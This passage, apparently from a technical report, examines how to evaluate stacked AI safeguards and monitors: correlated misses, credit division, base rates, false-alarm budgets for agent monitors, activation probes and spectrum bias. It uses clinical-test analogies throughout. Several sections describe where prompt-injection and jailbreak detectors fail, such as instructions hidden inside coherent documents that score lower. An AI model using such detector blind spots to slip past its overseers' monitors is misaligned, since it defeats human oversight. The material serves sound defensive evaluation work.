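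Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards, using 100 harmful behaviours and two small open models from 2023. When they attacked the safeguards separately on the first model, the pairs that did not include the guard had a φ of 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a φ of 0.62, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so these values are not clear evidence of a shared weakness. Differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the average association on the first model and 34% on the second.

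Two of the safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 on identical inputs. Neither had blocked any of the 800 requests, so both had passed on the target model's own behaviour. The correlation was high because both controls were inactive, not because they shared a blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same requests, which makes such cases easy to recognise.

The combined system did worse than the separate measurements suggested. The guard was removed for this comparison so that enough attacks would succeed. When the other six safeguards were tested separately, 47% of the behaviours got past all six, so the six together should have let through 47%. They let through 57%. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five lowered the figure by 8 percentage points instead of the expected 18.

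False refusals were also higher than expected. Based on their separate results, the seven safeguards together were expected to refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused to be refused. This is probably because some safeguards change how the target model answers instead of just blocking requests. For example, one adds an instruction that encourages refusal, which can change the text that the next safeguard examines.

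These figures come from weak models and one set of safeguards, and they also depend on the attacker. The guard alone let through 3% of attempts under one attack method and 19% under another that used about a thirtieth as many tries. Knowing how often controls miss the same input helps an operator choose which ones to combine, but an operator who expects determined attackers also has to test the combined controls against them.

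### Dividing credit between overlapping controls

When controls overlap, it is unclear how much of a stack's success to credit to each one. In the invented service, the stack and the guard together stop 960 harmful requests a day, and each one's share depends on which one an evaluator counts first.

| | Counted first | Counted last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guard | 950 | 60 | 505 |
| Existing stack | 900 | 10 | 455 |

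The averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among players. With more than two controls, the evaluator averages what each control adds across every possible order of adding them. The shares always add up to the total, here 960, which makes the method attractive for dividing a bill or a budget among teams.

The Shapley value is misleading for deciding whether to add or remove a control. Suppose a vendor sells the operator an exact copy of the existing stack. The copy stops no additional harm, but its Shapley value is 450, because it would have stopped 900 requests if it had come first. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, describe the same problem with the inputs to a statistical model. In their example, three variables form a chain in which each one is the previous one plus noise, and the last one determines the outcome, again with noise. The first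 two add nothing once the third is known, but still receive about 11% and 28% of the credit.

Zheng and Raskutti propose using a control's smallest contribution across all orders instead of its average. When any single control can block a request, a control never adds more catches by coming later, so its smallest contribution is what it adds when it comes last. By this measure, the copy adds zero catches and the guard adds 60. The operator needs the 60 when deciding whether to add the guard to the existing stack.

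The choice also affects the guard's number of false alarms per catch. The guard has about 19 when averaged over both orders (9,495 false alarms and 505 catches), but 150 when added to the existing stack (9,000 false alarms and 60 catches). The averaged figure is lower because half its weight goes to a service with no other protection, and the operator does not run such a service. *Feature Importance* (2023) makes a related objection to Shapley values in statistics, questioning why a variable's importance should depend on every possible smaller model.

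Counting each control last has its own weakness, which *Feature Importance* also attributes to correlation. If the operator installed the exact copy, both the original and the copy would score zero, since removing either one alone would change nothing. An operator who removed both on that basis would lose all 900 catches. The operator therefore has to remove controls one at a time and measure again after each removal.

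## Base rates and the cost of false alarms

Adding the guard to the existing stack causes 150 false alarms for every extra catch. That ratio depends on both the base rate and the guard's accuracy, so the same guard would produce a different ratio for an operator with a higher or lower share of harmful traffic.

### Predictive value from Bayes' rule

A test measures how often the guard flags a harmful request. Someone looking at a flagged request needs the reverse, the probability that it is harmful, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A share πr of all requests is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the harmful part of the total:

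PPV = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the guard alone, the formula gives the same 8.7% as the daily counts did. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds of harm after a flag = π / (1 − π) × r / f

The odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 999. The guard is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one, so a flag raises the odds to 95 to 999.

If the guard is an add-on, the calculation has to start from the requests that the existing stack lets through. Of these, 100 are harmful and 997,002 are harmless, so the odds that a request is harmful are now about 1 to 9,970. The guard flags 60% of these harmful requests and 0.9% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 66. It therefore adds flags on 60 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, for a PPV of 0.66%. This is lower than 8.7% mostly because the stack has already removed nine-tenths of the harmful requests. Better existing controls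 leave a smaller share of harmful requests, so the next control tends to raise more false alarms for each one it catches.

The next table shows how the results change with the base rate if the controls' error rates stay the same.

| Base rate | PPV of the guard alone | PPV of its additional flags | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 6.3% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.66% | 150 |
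| 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.007% | 15,000 |

In the bottom row, the guard blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests a day and stops about four more harmful ones a week.

Experts also overlook base rates. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found signs of this in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid (a wrist bone), and a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity comes back positive. The chance of a fracture is then only about 15%.

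### Tests that do worse than no test

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone would. They added that published studies of tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers could seldom tell whether a test met this standard.

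Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gives the example of a test sign that identifies 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, the sign misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and mislabels 135 of the 900 who are not. That makes 150 errors, compared with 100 for a psychologist who called nobody psychotic.

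With no test, every case of the disorder is an error, so the error rate is π. With the test, the error rate is π(1 − r) + (1 − π)f. The test therefore reduces errors only if πr is greater than (1 − π)f, which means that more than half of its positive results must be correct. The guard is far from meeting this condition. Used alone, it makes 10,040 errors a day, while a service with no controls makes 1,000.

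Meehl also asks when a change to a test improves decisions, which is the question for an add-on control. The change reduces total errors only if

increase in recall / increase in false positive rate > (1 − π) / π

Improving a test reduces total errors only if the increase in its detection rate, divided by the increase in its false positive rate, exceeds the ratio of negative to positive cases. Suppose an improved index of schizophrenia detects another 20% of schizophrenic patients and wrongly flags another 5% of the rest. The increases have a ratio of 4, but in a clinic where a tenth of patients are schizophrenic, it would have to exceed 9. Adding the guard to the existing controls raises recall by 6 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.9, a ratio of 6.7. At the service's base rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would have to exceed 999.

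These conditions treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Meehl notes that anyone who considers one error worse can include the ratio of their severity in the inequality, and most operators would accept many false alarms to stop one serious harm. Very rare outcomes remain difficult even with this adjustment. Meehl knew of a clinic that had treated about 5,000 outpatients in eight years without a suicide, and he doubted that its psychologists should spend their time scoring tests for suicide risk.

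### Intrusion detection and ignored alarms

Intrusion detection in computer security is a closer parallel to AI safeguards. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is therefore about 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

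Recall affects the PPV much less than the false positive rate does. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces the PPV only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor for intrusion detection. Several detectors in the studies he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although some came close to the target.

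He chose this target because a person has to respond to the alarms. There were no experiments on security staff, but research in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. A guard that sends its flags to human reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of real cases than its measured recall, because reviewers who see 150 false alarms for each real case may stop looking carefully. Automatic blocking avoids this problem, but every false alarm then blocks a legitimate customer request.

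Suppose the operator of the invented service wanted at least half of the flags to be correct. At 95% recall, the guard alone would need a false positive rate below about 0.095%, a tenth of its actual rate. If the guard were added to the stack and still caught 60 harmful requests that the stack missed, it could wrongly flag at most 60 of the 997,002 harmless requests that the stack lets through, or 0.006%.

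An operator can also respond less drastically to a single flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system used at Anthropic. In one version, a classifier that uses little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. If a first stage like this passed on 95% of the harmful requests in the invented service, the base rate at the second stage would be about 0.95% instead of 0.1%.

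### Published figures on real traffic

An operator needs the base rate to calculate a PPV, but AI developers usually publish other figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. These flag rates include both correct flags and false alarms. At most 5 in 10,000 exchanges were therefore both harmful and flagged by the newer system, and the true number could be far smaller. The flag rate also leaves out harmful exchanges that the system missed.

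In principle, an operator can work backwards from a flag rate:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Estimating the base rate from the share of traffic flagged works badly when harm is rare, because a small error in the false positive rate, f, changes the estimate a lot. The invented guard flags 1.094% of traffic. If the operator knows that f is exactly 1%, this gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. If the operator thinks f is 0.95%, the estimate rises to 0.15%, and at 1.05% it falls to 0.05%.

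The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a more recent case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the company's biological weapons filters had not run on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the human messages in about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

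That is roughly one unexplained flagged transcript per two million exchanges, and perhaps none of these transcripts involved real misuse. But the figure covers one type of harm and about 50,000 paid contractors, who may behave differently from customers. Staff did not read the unflagged transcripts, so the count excludes any misuse the screening model missed.

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic's January update). Neither count comes with the total number of accounts or requests. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or stricter enforcement.

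An operator can get a better estimate of the base rate by labelling a random sample of its own traffic, but the sample has to be large. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 requests would contain about ten harmful ones. An operator who found exactly ten could conclude only that the base rate was probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. With so much uncertainty, it makes sense to report the PPV for several plausible base rates.

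### Reweighting a balanced benchmark

Many benchmarks contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, so the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) depends largely on the benchmark's design. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the guard would flag 950 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Its PPV would be 99%, compared with 8.7% in real traffic.

To correct this, the evaluator gives each test case a weight equal to its group's share of real traffic divided by its group's share of the test set. At a base rate of 0.1%, harmful cases have a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and harmless ones have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. Each false positive in the test therefore counts as much as 999 true positives:

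PPV = 950 / (950 + 10 × 999) = 8.7%

The same weights work for the increment if the evaluator counts only requests that the guard flags and the stack does not. In a balanced test, these would be 60 harmful requests and about 9 harmless ones. After reweighting, there are again 150 false alarms per catch.

Reweighting also magnifies chance error. Ten false positives in 1,000 harmless cases are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the reweighted PPV could be from 5% to 17%. Even a guard with no false positives in that sample could have a true rate of 0.3%, which would give a PPV of 24%. A benchmark for rare harm therefore needs many more harmless cases than harmful ones. The harmless cases also have to resemble what real users send, because reweighting corrects only the proportions of the two groups.

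### False alarms per step and per task

For an AI agent, the false positive rate also depends on what counts as a case. An agent may take many steps to complete one task, and a monitor that checks each step can interrupt the task at any of them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly the errors add up. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

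1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of steps in harmless tasks and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 23% of five-step tasks, 40% of ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step tasks. Keeping that rate to 5% for ten-step tasks would require it to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of steps. But errors within a task are often not independent, because a monitor that misreads one step may misread the next for the same reason. Without assuming independence, a 5% rate per step implies only that between 5% and 50% of ten-step tasks will have a false alarm, so the evaluator has to measure the rate on complete tasks.

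False alarms that accumulate over the steps of a task also lower the PPV. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's tasks are harmful, each task has ten steps, and each harmful task contains one harmful step. A monitor with the guard's error rates would flag about 95% of the harmful tasks and, if its errors were independent, 9.6% of the harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged tasks would be harmful, compared with 8.7% of the flagged requests in the chat service.

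### Activation probes on a fixed false-alarm budget

Gao used four datasets to measure how much adding activation probes to a text-only monitor increases recall. The text monitor was a word-based classifier on the first dataset, and on the others it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%, and kept it fixed for the test.

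| Dataset | What the monitors predict | Recall, text only | Recall, text and probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.38 | 0.64 | +0.26 |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse | 0.61 | 0.72 | +0.11 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | No valid threshold | No valid threshold | None measured |

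The largest gain is uncertain, partly because Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the thresholds on Models Under Pressure. Each monitor's threshold was the highest score it gave any of those cases, so one unusual case could shift either threshold. The monitors' false positive rates were 0.3% and 0.7%, far below the 5% limit. With a 10% limit, the gain was only 0.08 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.22).

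The LASR result is firmer, because Gao had 372 harmless cases and the combined monitor raised fewer false alarms than the text monitor (2.4% against 4.7%). Some test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 0.08 on the 762 requests that did not. On AgentDojo, the text monitor caught two of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction, and the combined monitor caught one.

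The AgentDojo results also show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still fail as an alarm. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. This is partly because Gao calculated the AUROC on single attempts but counted alarms over ten attempts at the same task. One high-scoring safe attempt among the ten could use up the false-alarm budget, which forced the threshold upwards. The text monitor also did worse with more attempts. It caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each task had one attempt and 2 of 38 when each had ten, although these are different sets of cases.

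Optimising for AUROC can even lead a developer to choose the wrong probe. On LASR, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 compared with 0.934), but at the 10% limit it had higher recall (0.81 compared with 0.78) and raised fewer false alarms. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing the earlier results, and a similar probe for the 5% limit did worse than the original.

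Gao also cautions that a gain doesn't prove that probes use information that isn't in the text. Activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so a good enough text monitor could in principle do just as well. For a deployer, a probe's advantage may simply be that it costs less to run. In Gao's test, reading the activations added no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time.

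### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

ST-WebAgentBench has no result because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, too few to certify even a 10% false positive rate. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count their zero false positives as a success.

An operator needs at least 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that a control's false positive rate is no higher than 5%, and many more for a stricter limit. Suppose the operator collects m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases come from the lowest-scoring 95% of harmless traffic, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. This probability is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59.

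| Limit on the false positive rate | Minimum number of harmless cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.006% | About 50,000 |

The last row is the rate at which half of the guard's additional flags would be correct. Repeated attempts at one task do not count as separate cases. These case counts are minimums, and a threshold set at the highest harmless score may catch very little. With more cases, the operator can choose a lower threshold and keep the same confidence. Gao could use the second-highest of 100 scores on AgentDojo and the twelfth-highest of 372 on LASR.

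### Risk-controlled thresholds and their assumptions

Gao's method is a form of risk control, which uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. Both count a false alarm if the monitor flags a safe output at any point while the model is writing it, so the false-alarm rate accounts for repeated checks.

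The weaker version keeps the false positive rate below the limit ε on average, over all the sets of cases the operator might have drawn. If k of the n safe cases would trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

An operator can set the alarm threshold so that the true false-alarm rate stays below a limit on average. With 100 safe cases and a 5% limit, this allows four false alarms. The true rate would average just under 5%, but it would exceed 5% in about 44% of such samples. The stronger version requires the true rate to stay below the limit with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Gao's calculation of this kind allows only one false alarm in 100 cases. The extra confidence requires a stricter threshold, which usually lowers recall.

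Neither version guarantees that the monitor catches much. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments on harmful content, false alarms stayed within the limits on both datasets. A detector trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful outputs on one dataset, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% on the other. A 5% false-alarm limit is also very loose for a service where harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1% and 95% recall, a monitor that reached this limit would have a PPV of about 1.9%.

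Both versions assume that the cases used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as later traffic, and the stronger version in Gao's study also requires them to be independent. When these assumptions fail, the false alarm rate can exceed the intended limit. On AgentDojo, Gao set the probe's threshold for at most 10% false alarms, but the rate on new tasks was 18.7%. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, a rate that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

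The false-alarm limit also applies only to traffic as a whole. At the 5% setting, the AgentDojo text monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. The 14% is very uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms. Still, an operator whose customers mostly use one tool would have to set the threshold using cases from that tool.

When a guarantee limits false alarms, the operator sets the threshold using only harmless cases, so a new jailbreak can lower recall without changing how often the control flags ordinary users. Changes in ordinary use threaten this limit more than new attacks do, for example when a product gains a new feature or starts serving a new profession. A limit on missed harm is much harder to maintain because it requires a sample of future attacks.

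## Spectrum bias: when test cases are easier than real ones

The calculations for different base rates assumed that a control's recall and false positive rate stay the same wherever it runs. In practice, both change with the kinds of cases it is used on. In medicine, for example, doctors measure a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) in the blood of people with bowel cancer. CancerNetwork's *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* describes 358 patients who came to surgery with colon cancer. CEA was above the cut-off in 4% of those with stage I cancer, and in 25%, 44% and 65% at the three later stages. Recall would be about 35% in a study with equal numbers of patients at each stage, but 65% in a study of only the most advanced cancers.

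The false positive rate also depends on which people without cancer are tested. More than 95% of 1,020 people at prevention clinics had CEA below the cut-off, but raised levels are more common in smokers and in patients with inflammatory conditions.

*Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) uses CEA as one of two examples to explain why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One reason was that researchers had studied too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

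### Cases near the cut-off

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this happens. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and doctors diagnose them using a cutoff. For diabetes, one cutoff is a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. A small measurement error can put someone with a true value of 7.1 below the cutoff, but not someone with a value of 12. Recall therefore depends on how many of the sick are close to the cutoff, and specificity depends on how many of the healthy are.

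Usher-Smith and her co-authors simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when everyone's values formed a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two separate groups. The base rate was the same in both populations, so it can't explain the difference.

They also use a hypothetical test for bacterial infection to show the effect on a doctor's decision. In a study that compares infected hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In a study of the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and a 50% chance by the second's. Using the local base rate in Bayes' rule therefore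 corrects only part of the error.

Harmful requests also vary in how obvious the harm is. Someone may ask outright for a bomb recipe, or ask a question about fertiliser that a farmer might also ask.

### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use "spectrum effect" for any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients. They call it a spectrum bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, which determine what a result says about a patient:

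positive likelihood ratio = r / f

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − r) / (1 − f)

As in the base-rate calculations, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by r / f, the recall divided by the false positive rate. A negative result multiplies them by (1 − r) / (1 − f). Elie and Coste applied the distinction to cervical smears from 1,781 women.

| Group | Share with disease | Recall | False positive rate | Positive likelihood ratio |
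|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 6% | 12.3 |
| Referred after an abnormal smear | 62% | 93% | 40% | 2.3 |

A woman with a positive smear at routine screening had about a 41% chance of disease. A doctor who used the ratio from the referral clinic would have estimated it at 12%.

Part of the difference probably arose because the pathologists knew the women's histories. When they read the smears without the histories and settled disagreements jointly, the false positive rate in the referred group fell to 23%.

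Age affected sensitivity and specificity, but in the original readings it had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios once the researchers accounted for clinic and human papillomavirus infection. Elie and Coste therefore class age's effect as a spectrum effect without a spectrum bias. This distinction can't be absolute, however. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either of those changes, at least one ratio must change too, even if the change is too small to detect.

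An operator needs to know both what a flag means and how much harm a control stops. For AI safeguards, the common definition of spectrum bias is therefore the more useful one. It is an error in estimated accuracy that occurs because the test cases differ in kind or severity from real ones.

### The sickest against the healthiest

The risk is greatest when researchers recruit patients and controls separately. The patients then tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) put it in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. They cite a review of 184 studies in which such designs overestimated performance about threefold. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

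diagnostic odds ratio = [r / (1 − r)] / [f / (1 − f)]

A threefold increase in the ratio can come from modest improvements in recall and false positive rate. A test with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a ratio of 36. Tripling that to 108 could mean 87% recall and a 6% false positive rate.

The size of the inflation is also uncertain. The threefold estimate had a 95% interval of 2.0 to 4.5. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated a 4.9-fold inflation for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies used such a design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

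Some tests show little or no inflation. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, removing four studies with separately recruited controls did not materially change the results, although only five studies remained. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for trials that included healthy controls and 0.85 for trials without them, but does not test the difference.

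An evaluator can make the same mistake with an AI guard by testing it on openly harmful prompts and everyday chat. Suppose the invented service's daily traffic divides as follows.

| Kind of request | Number | Stack flags | Guard flags | Only the guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 800 | 795 | 795 | 5 |
| Disguised harmful | 200 | 105 | 155 | 55 |
| Everyday harmless | 979,000 | 800 | 4,990 | 4,600 |
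| Harmless but alarming | 20,000 | 1,198 | 5,000 | 4,400 |

On all traffic, the guard has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A test with only the openly harmful and everyday harmless requests would give 99.4% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. Even if the evaluator reweighted the results to the true base rate, the guard's estimated positive predictive value would be 16% instead of 8.7%.

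### Harmless cases that resemble attacks

Several test sets deliberately use harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. NotInject consists of 339 harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore". XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three small prompt-injection detectors and a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to do the same job. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 plain harmless prompts and then kept it fixed. The table shows the share of harmless cases each system flagged.

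| Harmless cases | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Prompted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

Of the three detectors, ProtectAI's flagged the fewest harmless prompts from the jailbreak collection but the most harmless emails and tables, so the choice of harmless cases can reverse a ranking. The detectors' thresholds were very low (0.004 to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the detectors might flag fewer harmless cases at their usual settings.

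Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested the same ProtectAI classifier as part of the LLM Guard toolkit. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 33% of attacks in a standard injection benchmark. In a test that used NotInject for the harmless prompts, it caught one attack out of 339. The attacks also differed, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop.

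A set like NotInject is no more typical of real traffic than plain chat is, because its creators chose prompts likely to fool detectors. If 2% of an operator's harmless requests resembled NotInject and the rest resembled the plain prompts, ProtectAI's detector would flag about 1.9% of harmless requests. That is nearly double its rate on plain prompts but far below its 46% rate on NotInject.

### Direct and indirect attacks

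Biswas also varied the harmful test cases. In a direct injection, the prompt itself is the attack, and in an indirect one, the attack is inside a document. The next table shows recall at the same fixed thresholds.

| Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Prompted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 86% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| Direct injections | 45% | 47% | 16% | 69% |
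| Indirect, inserting scams or misinformation | 35% | 78% | 10% | 53% |
| Indirect, changing only the form of the answer | 31% | 31% | 3% | 20% |

A vendor that tested the larger Prompt Guard on jailbreaks could report 99% recall, while a customer worried about instructions hidden in documents might get 31%. Indirect attacks are not always harder to detect, since the same detector caught more hidden scams than direct injections. Detection also depends on how the harmful request is worded, as Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect versions showed.

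Biswas investigated why detectors miss hidden instructions by surrounding the same harmless-sounding instructions with different text. ProtectAI's detector gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 when they were surrounded by 600 characters of a coherent document, and 0.600 when they were surrounded by neutral padding of the same length. The coherent text therefore lowered the score, an effect that a benchmark of bare instructions would not measure.

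A detector with low recall on a new kind of case can sometimes still recognise it, but its threshold is set too high. Qwen caught only 20% of the attacks in the last row, but its AUROC on them was 0.91 and it flagged 0.1% of harmless documents. An operator could catch more attacks by lowering its threshold for documents. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same task, which is worse than guessing, so a new threshold would not help.

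Hard cases would matter less if the attacks that detectors missed usually failed anyway. Biswas checked this by running the indirect injections on two small Qwen models. About two in five worked, and for every detector, missed attacks succeeded at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of caught attacks. But some of the successes were trivial, such as making the model answer in emoji.

### How test cases distort the increment

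Easy test cases can understate what a guard adds to existing controls, even though they make the guard look better when it is tested alone. In the invented service, the existing stack already catches 795 of the 800 openly harmful requests. In a test on only those requests, the guard would add 5 catches and raise recall by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6 points on real traffic.

Hard cases can have the opposite effect. On disguised requests alone, the gain would be 27.5 points. If the evaluator built the test from the 100 requests that the stack is known to miss, the stack's recall would be zero and the guard would appear to add 60 points. The guard does catch 60% of those requests, but they are only a tenth of harmful requests. Such a test also leaves out the 10 requests that only the stack catches, so the evaluator can't use it to decide whether the guard should replace the stack.

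How people found the known failures also matters. If the failures came from the new guard's own flags, the guard will catch them all. If users reported them, they may be the ones that are easiest to notice.

The choice of harmless test cases can even turn a measured gain into a loss. Akinrele and Gowda built a classifier based on word counts, then added flags for typical attack phrases, such as references to the system prompt. The table shows recall at a 10% false positive rate, averaged over three training samples.

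| Test set | Word counts | Word counts and phrase flags |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 68% | 80% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 40% | 40% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 28% | 18% |
| Injections and NotInject | 75% | 14% |

The gain in the first row is uncertain because each test had only 40 harmless prompts and the results varied by about 10 points between samples. The loss in the last row is far larger than that variation. NotInject's harmless prompts contain the kind of wording that the flags detect, so the flags raised those prompts' scores too.

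Another addition appeared to help most on the NotInject test. When Akinrele and Gowda combined a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, with rules about attempts to override instructions, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 11% to 28% on that test and by no more than 2 points on the other three. But with 339 harmless prompts, a 1% false positive rate is only three false alarms, and at a 10% rate the rules lowered recall on NotInject from 57% to 53%.

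### Sampling from real traffic

The most direct remedy is to test a control on the cases it will meet in use. Medical researchers often use consecutive sampling, recruiting every patient who meets fixed criteria during a set period so that they can't choose convenient cases. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of emergency doctors who used ultrasound to look for leg clots. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, while studies that selected patients in other ways found 100% sensitivity and specificities of 92% to 100%. The selective studies may have left out complicated patients or unclear scans.

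An AI operator can take every request from a set period or draw a random sample from its logs. A service that logs every request has a complete list to sample from, whereas hospitals rarely have a complete list of eligible patients. The sample should not come only from requests that the existing controls escalated to reviewers, because those controls have already removed many of the clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. In medicine, studies that selected patients because they had been referred for the test reported diagnostic odds ratios about half as high as those in studies that selected patients by symptoms.

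Evaluators should also keep requests that get no usable verdict from a control, such as when a guard times out or returns an unreadable answer. Pavlou and colleagues describe a cautious rule that counts an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm otherwise. In a review of heart scans, this rule gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other ways of handling unclear scans. If the live service lets requests without a usable verdict through, however, evaluators should count the harmless ones as passed rather than as false alarms.

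Because harmful requests are so rare, even a random sample of 100,000 requests from the invented service would include only about 20 disguised harmful ones. The sample would also include only attacks that people have already tried on that service.

### Results by type of case, and reweighting

Evaluators can add hard cases and report each type separately, so that a deployer can see which results apply to its traffic. But results from small groups are unreliable, and types of case often overlap. In the smear study, smoking, ethnic origin and education all seemed to affect accuracy, but none had an independent effect after Elie and Coste accounted for papillomavirus infection, clinic and age. They therefore recommend a regression model that includes several characteristics at once. Neither approach can reveal a weakness on a type of attack that nobody included or recorded.

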